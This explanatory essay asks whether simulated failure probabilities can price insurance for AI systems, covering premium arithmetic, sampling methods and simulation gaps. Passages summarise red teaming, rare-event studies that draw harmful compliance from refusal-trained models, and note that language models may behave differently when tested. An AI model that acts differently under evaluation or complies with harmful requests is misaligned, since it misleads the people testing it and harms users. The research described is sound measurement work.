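# Can Simulated Failure Probabilities Support Insurance Pricing for AI Systems?

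## What does an insurer need to know before it can set a price?

Under an insurance contract, the insurer agrees to cover a customer's possible losses in return for a fixed payment, called the premium. The insurer must set the premium before anyone knows what the losses will be. For cars, houses and surgeons, it bases the premium mainly on what similar customers claimed in the past. Businesses now also want cover for what their artificial intelligence systems might do, such as a chatbot promising a refund the company never offered or a coding agent deleting a live database, but there are almost no claims records for such events.

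Some insurers, start-ups and researchers propose using failure probabilities from simulations and tests instead. A failure probability is the chance that a system fails in a defined way per unit of use, such as a mile, a task or a conversation. A tester can estimate one by running the system many times in constructed situations and counting the failures. Whether an insurer can base a price on that estimate depends on what else goes into the price.

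### From expected loss to premium

The core of a premium is the expected loss, the part that pays for average claims. It is the product of three quantities:

expected loss = frequency × severity × exposure

Exposure is the amount of insured activity. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. A hypothetical retailer's customer-service agent holds one million conversations a year. If one conversation in 500,000 leads to a claim, and a claim costs $20,000 on average, the insurer should expect two claims a year and a total annual loss of $40,000.

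An insurer that charged $40,000 would go broke, because it also has costs of its own. Say it spends $6,000 on staff and systems for this policy, and adds $10,000 for uncertainty, since the estimate may be wrong and it must keep capital on hand for bad years. Commission and tax take 15% of the premium and the insurer wants 5% as profit. Then:

premium = ($40,000 + $6,000 + $10,000) ÷ (1 − 0.15 − 0.05) = $70,000

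The expected loss ratio, claims paid divided by premiums earned, is 57%. If the true frequency is one claim in 250,000 conversations, expected claims rise to $80,000 and the loss ratio to 114%. The insurer could not reliably detect this mistake from the retailer's first year of claims. If claims arrive at random, a firm that averages two a year has four or more in about one year in seven, and a firm that averages four has two or fewer in about one year in four.

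The formula that Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose for AI systems has the same skeleton. They multiply severity, probability and exposure, adjust for the system's design, the customer's sector and the danger that one cause hits many customers together, and divide by one minus the profit margin. Severity, in their view, can often borrow from older kinds of claim, because a chatbot that leaks data or defames someone creates much the same legal bill as an employee who does so. They find probability harder, and it is here that they want test results to stand in for claims data. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover, so the report comes from inside the business it recommends.)

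### Many customers, many past claims

Claims on a single policy are hard to predict, but pooling many policies makes the total more predictable. If every claim costs exactly $20,000, the retailer's expected annual claims of $40,000 have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical swing, of about $28,000. For a thousand such retailers, the expected total is $40 million and the standard deviation is only about $0.9 million, or 2% of that total. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of policies, while premiums grow in proportion to the number of policies. This calculation holds only if the losses are independent, meaning that a bad year for one retailer doesn't change the chance of a bad year for another.

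The number of past claims matters for a similar reason. A frequency estimate based on a hundred independent claims is typically off by about 10%, compared with about 50% for an estimate based on four. Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance prices, therefore give a short record less weight relative to what they believed beforehand. They call the weight given to the record its credibility.

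Pooling policies evens out luck but doesn't correct a wrong estimate. If an insurer sets the frequency 10% too low across all thousand policies, it will be $4 million short, and selling more policies will increase the shortfall. This is important for simulated rates because the worry is usually bias in the simulation, which would affect every policy priced from it.

### What the customer knows

Now suppose the retailers are not identical. Half run careful systems with an expected loss of $20,000, and half run careless ones with an expected loss of $60,000. The average is still $40,000, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart quotes everyone $70,000. The same formula would give a careful firm a price of $45,000 based on its own risk, so the careful firms have reason to decline. If they all do, each remaining customer costs the insurer $76,500 in claims, expenses and commission. The insurer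 then raises its price, and the safer half of the remaining customers starts to leave too.

Adverse selection occurs when riskier customers buy more cover and the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Moral hazard arises after the sale, when a customer takes less care because someone else now bears the loss. For example, a firm with generous cover might drop the human reviewer who used to check its AI agent's refunds. Insurers try to limit both problems with deductibles, which leave part of each loss with the customer, and with inspections and policy conditions.

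There is already some, though weak, evidence of adverse selection in AI cover. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), published for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, reports a survey of 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions in six countries. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered severe failures with it, wanted cover more than others did. But heavy use is partly just exposure, which an insurer can ask about and charge for. Adverse selection requires differences that the insurer cannot see, and these seem to exist too. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar capability and age. The results varied dramatically, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed.

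Insurers also know little about their customers' systems. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, quoted in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), found that insurers cannot always tell whether a customer uses AI. A test of the customer's own system could therefore be useful to an insurer even if nobody trusted the resulting number as a claim frequency.

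### Regulated rates and the surplus market

The strength of evidence an insurer needs to support a price depends partly on where it sells. In the United States, insurers licensed by a state to sell a type of insurance, known as admitted insurers, generally file their policy wordings and rates with the state regulator. The rates must be adequate, not excessive and not unfairly discriminatory, and insurers usually defend them with claims statistics.

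Surplus lines insurers take risks that the admitted market turns down. They set rates and wordings largely as they choose, and their customers usually give up the protection of the state guarantee fund, which pays claims if an admitted insurer fails. New risks tend to start here because nobody yet has the statistics to defend a filed rate, and AI seems to be following this pattern so far. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, went through insurers' filings in 2026 and found no standalone AI policy in the admitted market. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* points out that filings give outsiders only a partial view because they do not cover the non-admitted market. A surplus lines insurer that prices from simulations has to convince itself and the reinsurers who share its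 losses, while an admitted insurer would also have to convince a regulator.

### The claims record for AI

The same RAND study, published by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson in September 2026, gives a fair picture of the public evidence. It drew on one database of 713 generative AI incidents and another of 249 lawsuits. Misinformation and deepfakes account for 599 of the incidents (84%), while 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concern intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

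The ordinary customer for AI insurance is a bank, hospital or retailer that buys a model and uses it. Neither majority describes that customer, because fraudsters who fake executives' voices are not policyholders, and the copyright suits target the companies that build the models. All other categories together contain 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) tells insurance brokers that their clients that deploy AI hardly appear in the data yet.

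Even those entries give an actuary little basis for estimating how often failures happen or how much they cost. Public incident databases rarely include losses in dollars, as Trout and colleagues note, so they seldom show severity. A list of failures can't give a failure rate, because nobody logs the conversations that went well. Counts also differ between sources. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 American generative AI lawsuits from 2020 to 2025, only 23% of them patent and copyright claims, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The two tallies evidently define an AI lawsuit differently.

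Insurers' private files are mostly no better. The insurer Allianz Commercial reported in November 2026 that AI is not among the top 20 causes in claims data, although businesses rank it as their second-biggest risk. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the company's explanation that AI losses end up under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' cover, and that most insurers cannot track them.

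Existing insurance policies already cover many AI losses without naming AI, which the industry calls silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) note that existing liability policies already respond to AI claims, and expect fears about insurability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They may well be right that insurers will pay, but that doesn't mean insurers have charged for the risk. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, found that general liability insurers do not currently model or price it.

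Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes the standard forms on which most American property and liability policies are based, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions during the year, and cites a press report that state regulators approved over 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Seven insurers account for over 60% of the filings in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big I, a trade body for insurance agents. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own, and RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO wording.

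Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports the argument that underwriters might refuse a customer altogether if they cannot exclude a risk they have not priced. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Exclusions also deprive insurers of data they need for pricing. Under silent cover, AI claims are recorded under other headings, but under an exclusion the insurer never pays the claim and never learns what it would have cost.

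### Why the record ages

Insurers with little claims data can normally collect more over time. According to an interviewee in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, cyber insurance has existed in substantive form for about 20 years, and insurers learned what they wanted to cover as claims came in. AI systems, however, change while claims are still coming in. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, and a liability claim can take years to settle.

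In their own rough index, reported incidents about doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by some 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. An insurer still using the 2023 rate in 2025 would have charged for about five times as many incidents as were reported. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and the index mixes very different kinds of harm. Severity, meanwhile, seems to be rising. An early, much-cited case over a refund policy made up by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. They think the wrongful death suits now before the courts could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

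Test results go out of date too, but a tester can rerun the test on a new version within days. Nobody can do that with a claims history, and this is probably the best argument for simulation. Jia and colleagues call simulation-based modelling "a promising direction" because historical losses are scarce. They also judged generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability, an exercise they describe as subjective. The worst problems were the largest possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's inability to see what customers are doing. A simulated failure rate mainly helps with estimating frequency, which they found to be a lesser difficulty and expect to have enough claims to estimate in the medium term.

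### What "support" could mean

Insurance pricing involves three tasks, and a simulated failure probability could be good enough for one but useless for another.

An insurer may only want a first price for a one-year policy that has a low payout limit and can be repriced at renewal. The estimate then has to get the general level roughly right. In the retailer example, expenses and commission leave $53,500 of the $70,000 premium for claims, so the true frequency could be about a third higher than the estimate before the insurer lost money. A larger charge for uncertainty allows for a larger error, as long as customers will still pay it.

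To rank customers by risk, an insurer needs accurate relative failure rates more than accurate absolute ones. If a simulation understates every customer's failure rate by a factor of five, a careful retailer still ranks as safer than a careless one, and the insurer can correct the rates once some claims arrive. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error differs between customers, for instance because one of them has tuned its system to the test.

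An insurer sets its capital according to how much it could lose in a very bad year. European rules, for example, require insurers to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose there is one chance in 200 each year that a fault in a shared model gives all thousand retailers one extra $20,000 claim. This adds $100 to each retailer's expected loss, which barely changes the price and doesn't change the ranking. But in the year the fault occurs, it adds $20 million to the claims of a pool that ordinarily vary by $0.9 million. The insurer could not learn the probability of such a year by testing each retailer's system separately, however many tests it ran.

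## How does a simulation produce a failure probability?

A simulated failure probability is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. The tester decides what counts as a failure and which situations to run. A good system seldom fails, so there are few failures to count, and a small count leaves a large sampling error, the error that comes from seeing only some of the situations a system could meet. Even if a simulator matched real use perfectly, which none does, sampling error would prevent testers from estimating many of the numbers an insurer wants.

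### Counting failures

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, estimated the failure probability of a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. They defined a failure as missing a runway that is there. Then they wrote down an operating profile, which is the situations a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. In their profile, the angle of approach varied around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and the distance to the runway went up to four nautical miles, with short distances more likely. A flight simulator turned any pair of values into an image for the network.

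The simplest route from there to a probability is Monte Carlo estimation. The tester draws situations at random from the profile, runs the system on each and counts the failures. If k of n runs fail:

estimated failure probability = k ÷ n

This number depends on the earlier choices of failure definition and profile. For the retailer's customer-service agent, a failure could mean a wrongly promised refund or any false statement about company policy, and the broader definition gives a higher rate. A profile drawn from a year of chat logs includes angry customers in their true proportion, while a set of test questions written by engineers probably doesn't. Moss and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the profile, and they suggest learning it from flight records.

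The last step is to put an interval around the estimate. For rare failures in independent runs, the typical error is about 1/√k of the estimate, where k is the number of failures the tester sees. The same formula applies to a record of k claims. If the retailer's agent causes one claim in 500,000 conversations, reducing the error to 10% takes a hundred failures, or about 50 million simulated conversations. Even at one cent each, these would cost $500,000, or seven times the annual premium.

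### When the test finds nothing

Often k is zero. Nobody should conclude that the system never fails, but the tester can work out how high the failure probability could be before a clean test becomes surprising. If the true probability is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n independent runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

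To show that a system fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total, and if two fail, 6.3 million. A system that fails exactly once in a million runs has only a 5% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. To have an even chance of passing, a system must be about four times safer than the target. Proving that a self-driving car is safe through road testing is slow for the same reason.

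A thousand test conversations without a failure only put the agent's failure probability below 0.3%. Over the retailer's million conversations a year, that allows up to 3,000 failures, while the $70,000 premium was based on two claims. The agent may well be far better than the bound, but the test gives an insurer no reason to prefer an estimate of two failures a year to one of 200.

The 3/n bound also requires independent draws from the whole profile. If a tester runs a thousand slight rewordings of one complaint, the bound applies only to that complaint.

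### Making failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, then correcting for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in the operating profile and q(x) its probability in the test, then:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each run has weight p/q, so a situation that the tester has made a thousand times more common gets a weight of one thousandth.

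Suppose the retailer's agent fails only in disputes over expired gift vouchers. These come up in one conversation in 10,000, and the agent mishandles 2% of them, so the overall failure rate is one in 500,000. Ten thousand ordinary test conversations would contain about one such dispute and almost certainly no failure. The tester instead draws half of the 10,000 from voucher disputes and half from the normal profile. About 5,000 are then disputes, and the agent mishandles about 100 of them. Each failure is given a weight of roughly 1/5,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/5,000) ÷ 10,000, or one in 500,000. The typical error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need 50 million conversations to match that.

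The method depends on the tester knowing where failures occur. If the agent also fails, for some unrelated reason, in one of every 200,000 ordinary conversations, the true failure probability is three and a half times the estimate. But the test includes only about 5,000 ordinary conversations, so 97 or 98 tests out of 100 will find none of these failures, and the tester will report the same estimate as before with the same 10% error. In the others, a single ordinary failure has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate about a hundredfold. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased because the rare huge overestimates balance the many underestimates on average, but an insurer who commissions one test will most likely get an underestimate.

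### Learning where the failures are

Real testers don't know about the vouchers in advance. Bayesian safety validation, the method of Moss and colleagues, searches for the dangerous situations during testing. The tester fits a surrogate to the runs so far. This is a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts whether the system will fail in any given situation, along with how uncertain that prediction is. Each round adds three runs: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one at the predicted border between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region. All three choices favour situations that are common in the operating profile. At the end, the tester evaluates the surrogate at 250,000 points and weights each result by the point's probability in the profile.

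On the runway detector, 571 of 999 runs failed. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in that many runs, and would need about 17,000 runs to produce a hundred. The estimated failure rate settled at 0.58% after just over 400 runs. Nobody knows the detector's true rate, so the estimate can't be checked against it, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the error was below 1% after 999 runs. All of these problems had only two variables, while a conversation with a customer can't be described by a short list of variables.

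Moss and colleagues also tested their three rules separately and together on one of the artificial problems, with 90 runs each time. When they sampled only the predicted failure region, 71% of runs failed and the probability estimate was off by 22%. With all three rules, which also sample outside that region, only 30% of runs failed, but the error fell to 4%.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) estimated failure probabilities for systems that act over many steps, including a car approaching a pedestrian and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. They trained a neural network to choose a disturbance at each step, such as a sensor error or a change in the pedestrian's speed, based on the system's current state. Training gradually shifts the network towards disturbances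 that end in failure, and importance weights correct the estimate for this shift. The four test systems failed between 20 and 66 times in a million runs. With 50,000 runs per trial, the average error was 28% to 81% for plain Monte Carlo and 6% to 18% for the learned method.

They compared accuracy at a fixed budget and gave no figure for runs saved. The error of plain sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the learned method's accuracy would take very roughly 9 to 180 times as many plain runs, depending on the system. The upper figure is shaky because it comes from ten trials and a reference value that is uncertain by about 7%.

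The voucher problem actually occurred in the same comparison. One of the four systems was a pendulum that could fall to the left or the right. An older method, which applies the same distribution of disturbances at every step, learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and hardly varied between trials, so a tester who repeated the exercise would have taken the agreement as a good sign.

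### A guarantee for weighted samples

The 3/n bound doesn't apply to weighted runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound that does, and it holds for any finite number of runs N. With confidence 1 − β:

failure probability ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7W ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1))

Z is the importance-sampling estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. A fixed share of the tests comes from the ordinary profile, which keeps W finite. If that share is one half, as in the voucher example, no weight can exceed 2.

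In a test on a simulated quadrotor drone, with a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the upper bound on the failure probability was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling and a true value of about 1.37%. In a simulated cruise-control system with a failure probability of 0.8%, the bound also tightened faster than the plain-sampling bound with more runs.

Both systems fail often by an insurer's standards, and the guarantee is much less useful for rare failures. In the voucher example, with 10,000 weighted conversations and 95% confidence, the last term of the formula alone is 0.17%. That is more than 800 times the estimate, and higher than the 0.03% bound that 10,000 unweighted runs with no failures would give. Reducing the term to one in a million takes over 17 million conversations. A sharper inequality might lower that figure somewhat, but no sampling method can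 rule out rare failures in a region it has hardly sampled. In practice, an insurer can have an estimate that needs far fewer runs but assumes the tester has found every important kind of failure, or a guarantee that needs millions of runs.

### Evaluations, red teaming and injected faults

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to test AI systems with performance evaluations, red teaming and, where it applies, chaos testing (deliberately breaking parts of a system). They want the scores from the performance evaluations to stand in for claims data.

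A performance evaluation measures how often a system fails under the conditions expected in use. It gives a failure probability if the test cases are a random sample from the operating profile, or if the tester knows how to weight them to match that profile. Many published benchmarks meet neither requirement. An agent that gets 3% of benchmark questions wrong could fail in a much higher or lower share of customer conversations.

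Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. It can show how bad failures can be, but it doesn't give a failure probability. If a red team breaks the retailer's agent in 40 of 50 attempts, the 80% reflects the team's skill as much as the agent's weaknesses. Importance sampling also favors situations likely to cause failures, but the tester knows how much more common each situation has become and divides by that factor. A red team has no such factor to divide by. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes finding an input that triggers a failure from establishing how often the failure occurs.

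An insurer can still use a red team's findings to judge severity, and a tester can use them to decide what to oversample. The frequency of losses caused by attackers also depends on how many people attack the system and how persistent they are, which testing the system can't reveal.

Deliberately injecting faults into a simulation measures the chance of failure once a fault has happened. To learn how an error in one stage spreads to the next, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, corrupted the data inside a simulated self-driving car, for instance by adding noise to camera images or deleting points from the laser scan. They set the times and probabilities of these faults themselves. To get a failure rate, the tester has to multiply the chance of failure after a fault by how often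 the fault happens in use. If the retailer's order database times out in one conversation in 100,000, and the agent mishandles one timeout in ten, timeouts cause one failure per million conversations. The timeout rate has to come from the retailer's own logs.

### Rare answers from language models

Whether a language model gives a bad answer depends on which prompt a user happens to send and on the words the model generates, which are normally sampled at random. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. The failure probability is the average chance of a bad answer across all prompts in the operating profile.

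A test that asks each question once shows little of how a model's answers to the same question vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

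To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

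Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, down to one in a billion, by sampling from a copy of the model retrained to produce the event more often. For their most easily checked events, with probabilities below one in ten million, this was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even including the training. These events were simple, mostly whether a particular word fragment appeared in the text, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, 95% of estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is still a much wider range than the error of about a third that the retailer's premium leaves room for.

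Some estimators fail for events this rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied very small models and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate. Which method scored best depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. An insurer also has to decide how to weigh underestimates, which lead to claims its premiums don't cover, against overestimates, which raise premiums and drive customers away.

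Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They pause a batch of answers partway through, copy those that seem likely to end in failure, drop some of the harmless ones, and adjust the weights so that their total stays the same. The estimate is unbiased even if they misjudge which answers are likely to fail, though it then takes more samples. They can also reuse the answers if the definition of failure changes, which would help when an insurer rewrites its policy wording.

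The methods of Angell, Yang and Liu all use the model's internals, so neither a retailer that rents a closed model nor its insurer can apply them unless the developer cooperates. Each weight is a product over every word the model writes, so over an agent's long task, small differences between the original and the altered model build up until a few runs dominate the estimate. A conversation with several turns also needs a simulated user to supply the replies. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to such conversations but haven't tested the extension.

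### Forecasting from a small test

Rewording a prompt can enormously change its chance of getting a bad answer. Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword their requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. If a few prompts account for most of the risk, a small test will probably miss them.

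In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast these worst prompts from a sample that doesn't contain them. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, and estimate how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

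Suppose, as a made-up example, that the worst prompt in ten has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a hundred has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst in 1,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst in 10,000 about 1.7% and the worst in 100,000 about 6.5%.

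The main experiment used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make the substance. To save compute, the researchers used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 prompts, forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast with the measured value on four Anthropic models. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts. The new method gave underestimates 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, so its errors were more often overestimates, which an insurer would prefer.

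The worst prompt matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but an insurer cares more about aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20. In a smaller experiment that sampled real answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, the error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 50%. The probabilities in that experiment were much higher, which probably made them easier to forecast.

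They never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would require running that many. They also assumed that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, but warned that attackers may adapt.

Angell and colleagues later replaced the single harmful sentence with their importance-sampled estimates, which cover any answer that a judge model marks as harmful. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests, used 30% to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and found a close match. However, the 70% is little more than twice the size of the 30%, and both contain rewordings of the same 309 requests. This makes the test much easier than forecasting a year of customer conversations from a few thousand.

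## How far can a simulated failure rate be from the real one?

With enough computing time, a tester can measure very precisely how often a system fails in a simulator. But the insurer pays for failures in real use, and the rate there may be quite different. The difference between the two rates is the simulation gap. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, break down the disagreement between a simulated and a real-world estimate like this:

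simulated estimate − real-world estimate = sampling error in the simulation + simulation gap + sampling error in the real world

More simulation runs and more real data each reduce the sampling error in their own estimate of the failure rate, but only a better simulator can reduce the gap between the simulator's failure rate and the real one. Importance sampling doesn't reduce that gap, because it only estimates the simulator's failure rate in fewer runs.

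### Where the gap comes from

A system's failure rate is an average over the situations it meets:

failure rate = Σ (share of situation i in real use) × (failure rate in situation i)

If the operating profile gives the wrong share for each situation, the total failure rate will also be wrong, however realistic the simulated runs are. In the retailer's case, voucher disputes made up one conversation in 10,000. If the retailer starts selling more vouchers and disputes rise to one in 2,000, expected claims go from two a year to ten, although the agent hasn't changed. This is the easiest error to repair. A tester who recorded the failure rate for each situation can recalculate the total with the new shares without rerunning any tests, but someone has to notice that the shares have changed. Zhao and colleagues point out that, for cars, they change whenever there are new roads or roadworks.

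Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, estimate how likely a safety guarantee is to still hold when conditions change. They put an interval around each probability that a camera-based system misjudges its position, and compute the highest failure probability those intervals allow. Then they collect data in the new environment and estimate the chance that its error rates still lie inside the intervals. An insurer might learn, for instance, that the system fails at most 5% of the time, with 90% confidence that this limit still applies. In two small simulated tasks, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. But if the confidence drops to 20%, the insurer learns that the old limit may not apply, and the method doesn't provide a new failure rate.

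The simulated world can also be unrealistic. Its camera images may be too clear, or its customers may explain their problems too well. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence by hiding real failures, while one with faults of its own creates false alarms. False confidence leads an insurer to charge premiums that don't cover the claims, and false alarms lead it to quote prices that customers turn down.

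Some failures are missing from a simulation because nobody thought to include their cause. In the earlier example, timeouts in the retailer's order database caused one failure per million conversations. If the simulated database never times out, the tester will measure two failures per million when the real figure is three. The premium could cover claims up to about a third above the estimate, but this omission alone makes them 50% higher.

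Finally, a system may behave differently because it is being tested. Language models can do this even if the developer did not try to game the test.

These errors can also cancel out. A simulator that generates too many voucher disputes but makes them all too easy may give the right overall failure rate until the mix of conversations changes.

### Seventeen near-misses in 500 scenarios

Zhao and colleagues propose a check on whether a simulator is close enough to reality, and illustrate it with invented numbers. A self-driving car goes through 500 road scenarios drawn from its operating profile and has 17 near-misses, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios it has 45, or 2.25%. The simulator passes if the two estimates lie within 2 percentage points of each other with at least 95% confidence.

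The observed difference is 1.15 points. The standard errors, which measure the typical sampling error, are:

road: √(0.034 × 0.966 ÷ 500) = 0.81 points

simulation: √(0.0225 × 0.9775 ÷ 2,000) = 0.33 points

difference: √(0.81² + 0.33²) = 0.88 points

A normal distribution centred on 1.15 points with this standard error has only 83% of its area within the 2-point limit, so the simulator fails the check.

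The testers then double the simulated scenarios to 4,000 and see 102 near-misses. The figure rises from 83% to 91%, mostly because the simulated rate has risen from 2.25% to 2.55%. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, even unlimited simulation would have raised the figure only to about 85%, because the error from the 500 road scenarios would remain.

Next, the testers improve the simulator. It now produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9%, and barely passes. They run it 50,000 times, see 1,415 near-misses, and get a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7% to 3.0%.

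That narrow interval is for the near-miss rate in the simulator, and it doesn't contain the 3.4% measured on the road. The road data alone are compatible with a rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%. An insurer that used the narrow interval for the real rate would think the margin of error was about 5% of the estimate, when the road data, the only real evidence, put it at nearly 50% in either direction.

Passing the check shows only that two estimates agree within a chosen tolerance. It doesn't show that the simulated car has its near-misses in the same scenarios as the real one, or that the simulator would match a new set of roads. The testers adjusted their simulator and then compared it with the same 500 scenarios, so they may partly have fitted it to chance features of that sample. According to Zhao and colleagues, a simulator can pass because it happens to share the road sample's inaccuracy.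 Before anyone relies on the result, they want evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well its developers built it. They leave how to combine all this evidence to future work.

Chance alone can also cause a failed check. If the two true rates were equal, samples of these sizes would still differ by 1.15 points or more about one time in seven.

The check is also much less useful for rare failures. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is about 60% of the road rate in the example. The retailer's agent causes one claim in 500,000 conversations, so 500 real conversations would almost certainly produce no claims. A simulator in which the agent could never fail would match that result perfectly.

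### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Testers can learn more from the same real data by recreating each real run in the simulator and comparing the two outcomes. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions, uses these pairs to correct the simulated rate:

corrected rate = (1/N) Σ simⱼ + (1/n) Σ (realᵢ − simᵢ)

The first term is the failure rate in N additional simulated runs. The second, called the rectifier, is the average difference between the real and simulated outcomes in the n pairs.

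To extend the near-miss example with made-up numbers, suppose engineers recreate all 500 road scenarios and see 11 near-misses in the simulator, ten of them in scenarios that also had one on the road. The simulator shows six fewer near-misses than the road, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Adding this difference, the rectifier, to the 2.25% rate from the 2,000 other simulator runs gives an estimate of 3.45%. Its typical error is about 0.65 points, compared with 0.81 from the road data alone. Unlimited further simulation would reduce the error only to 0.56 points, because the rectifier would still come from 500 pairs.

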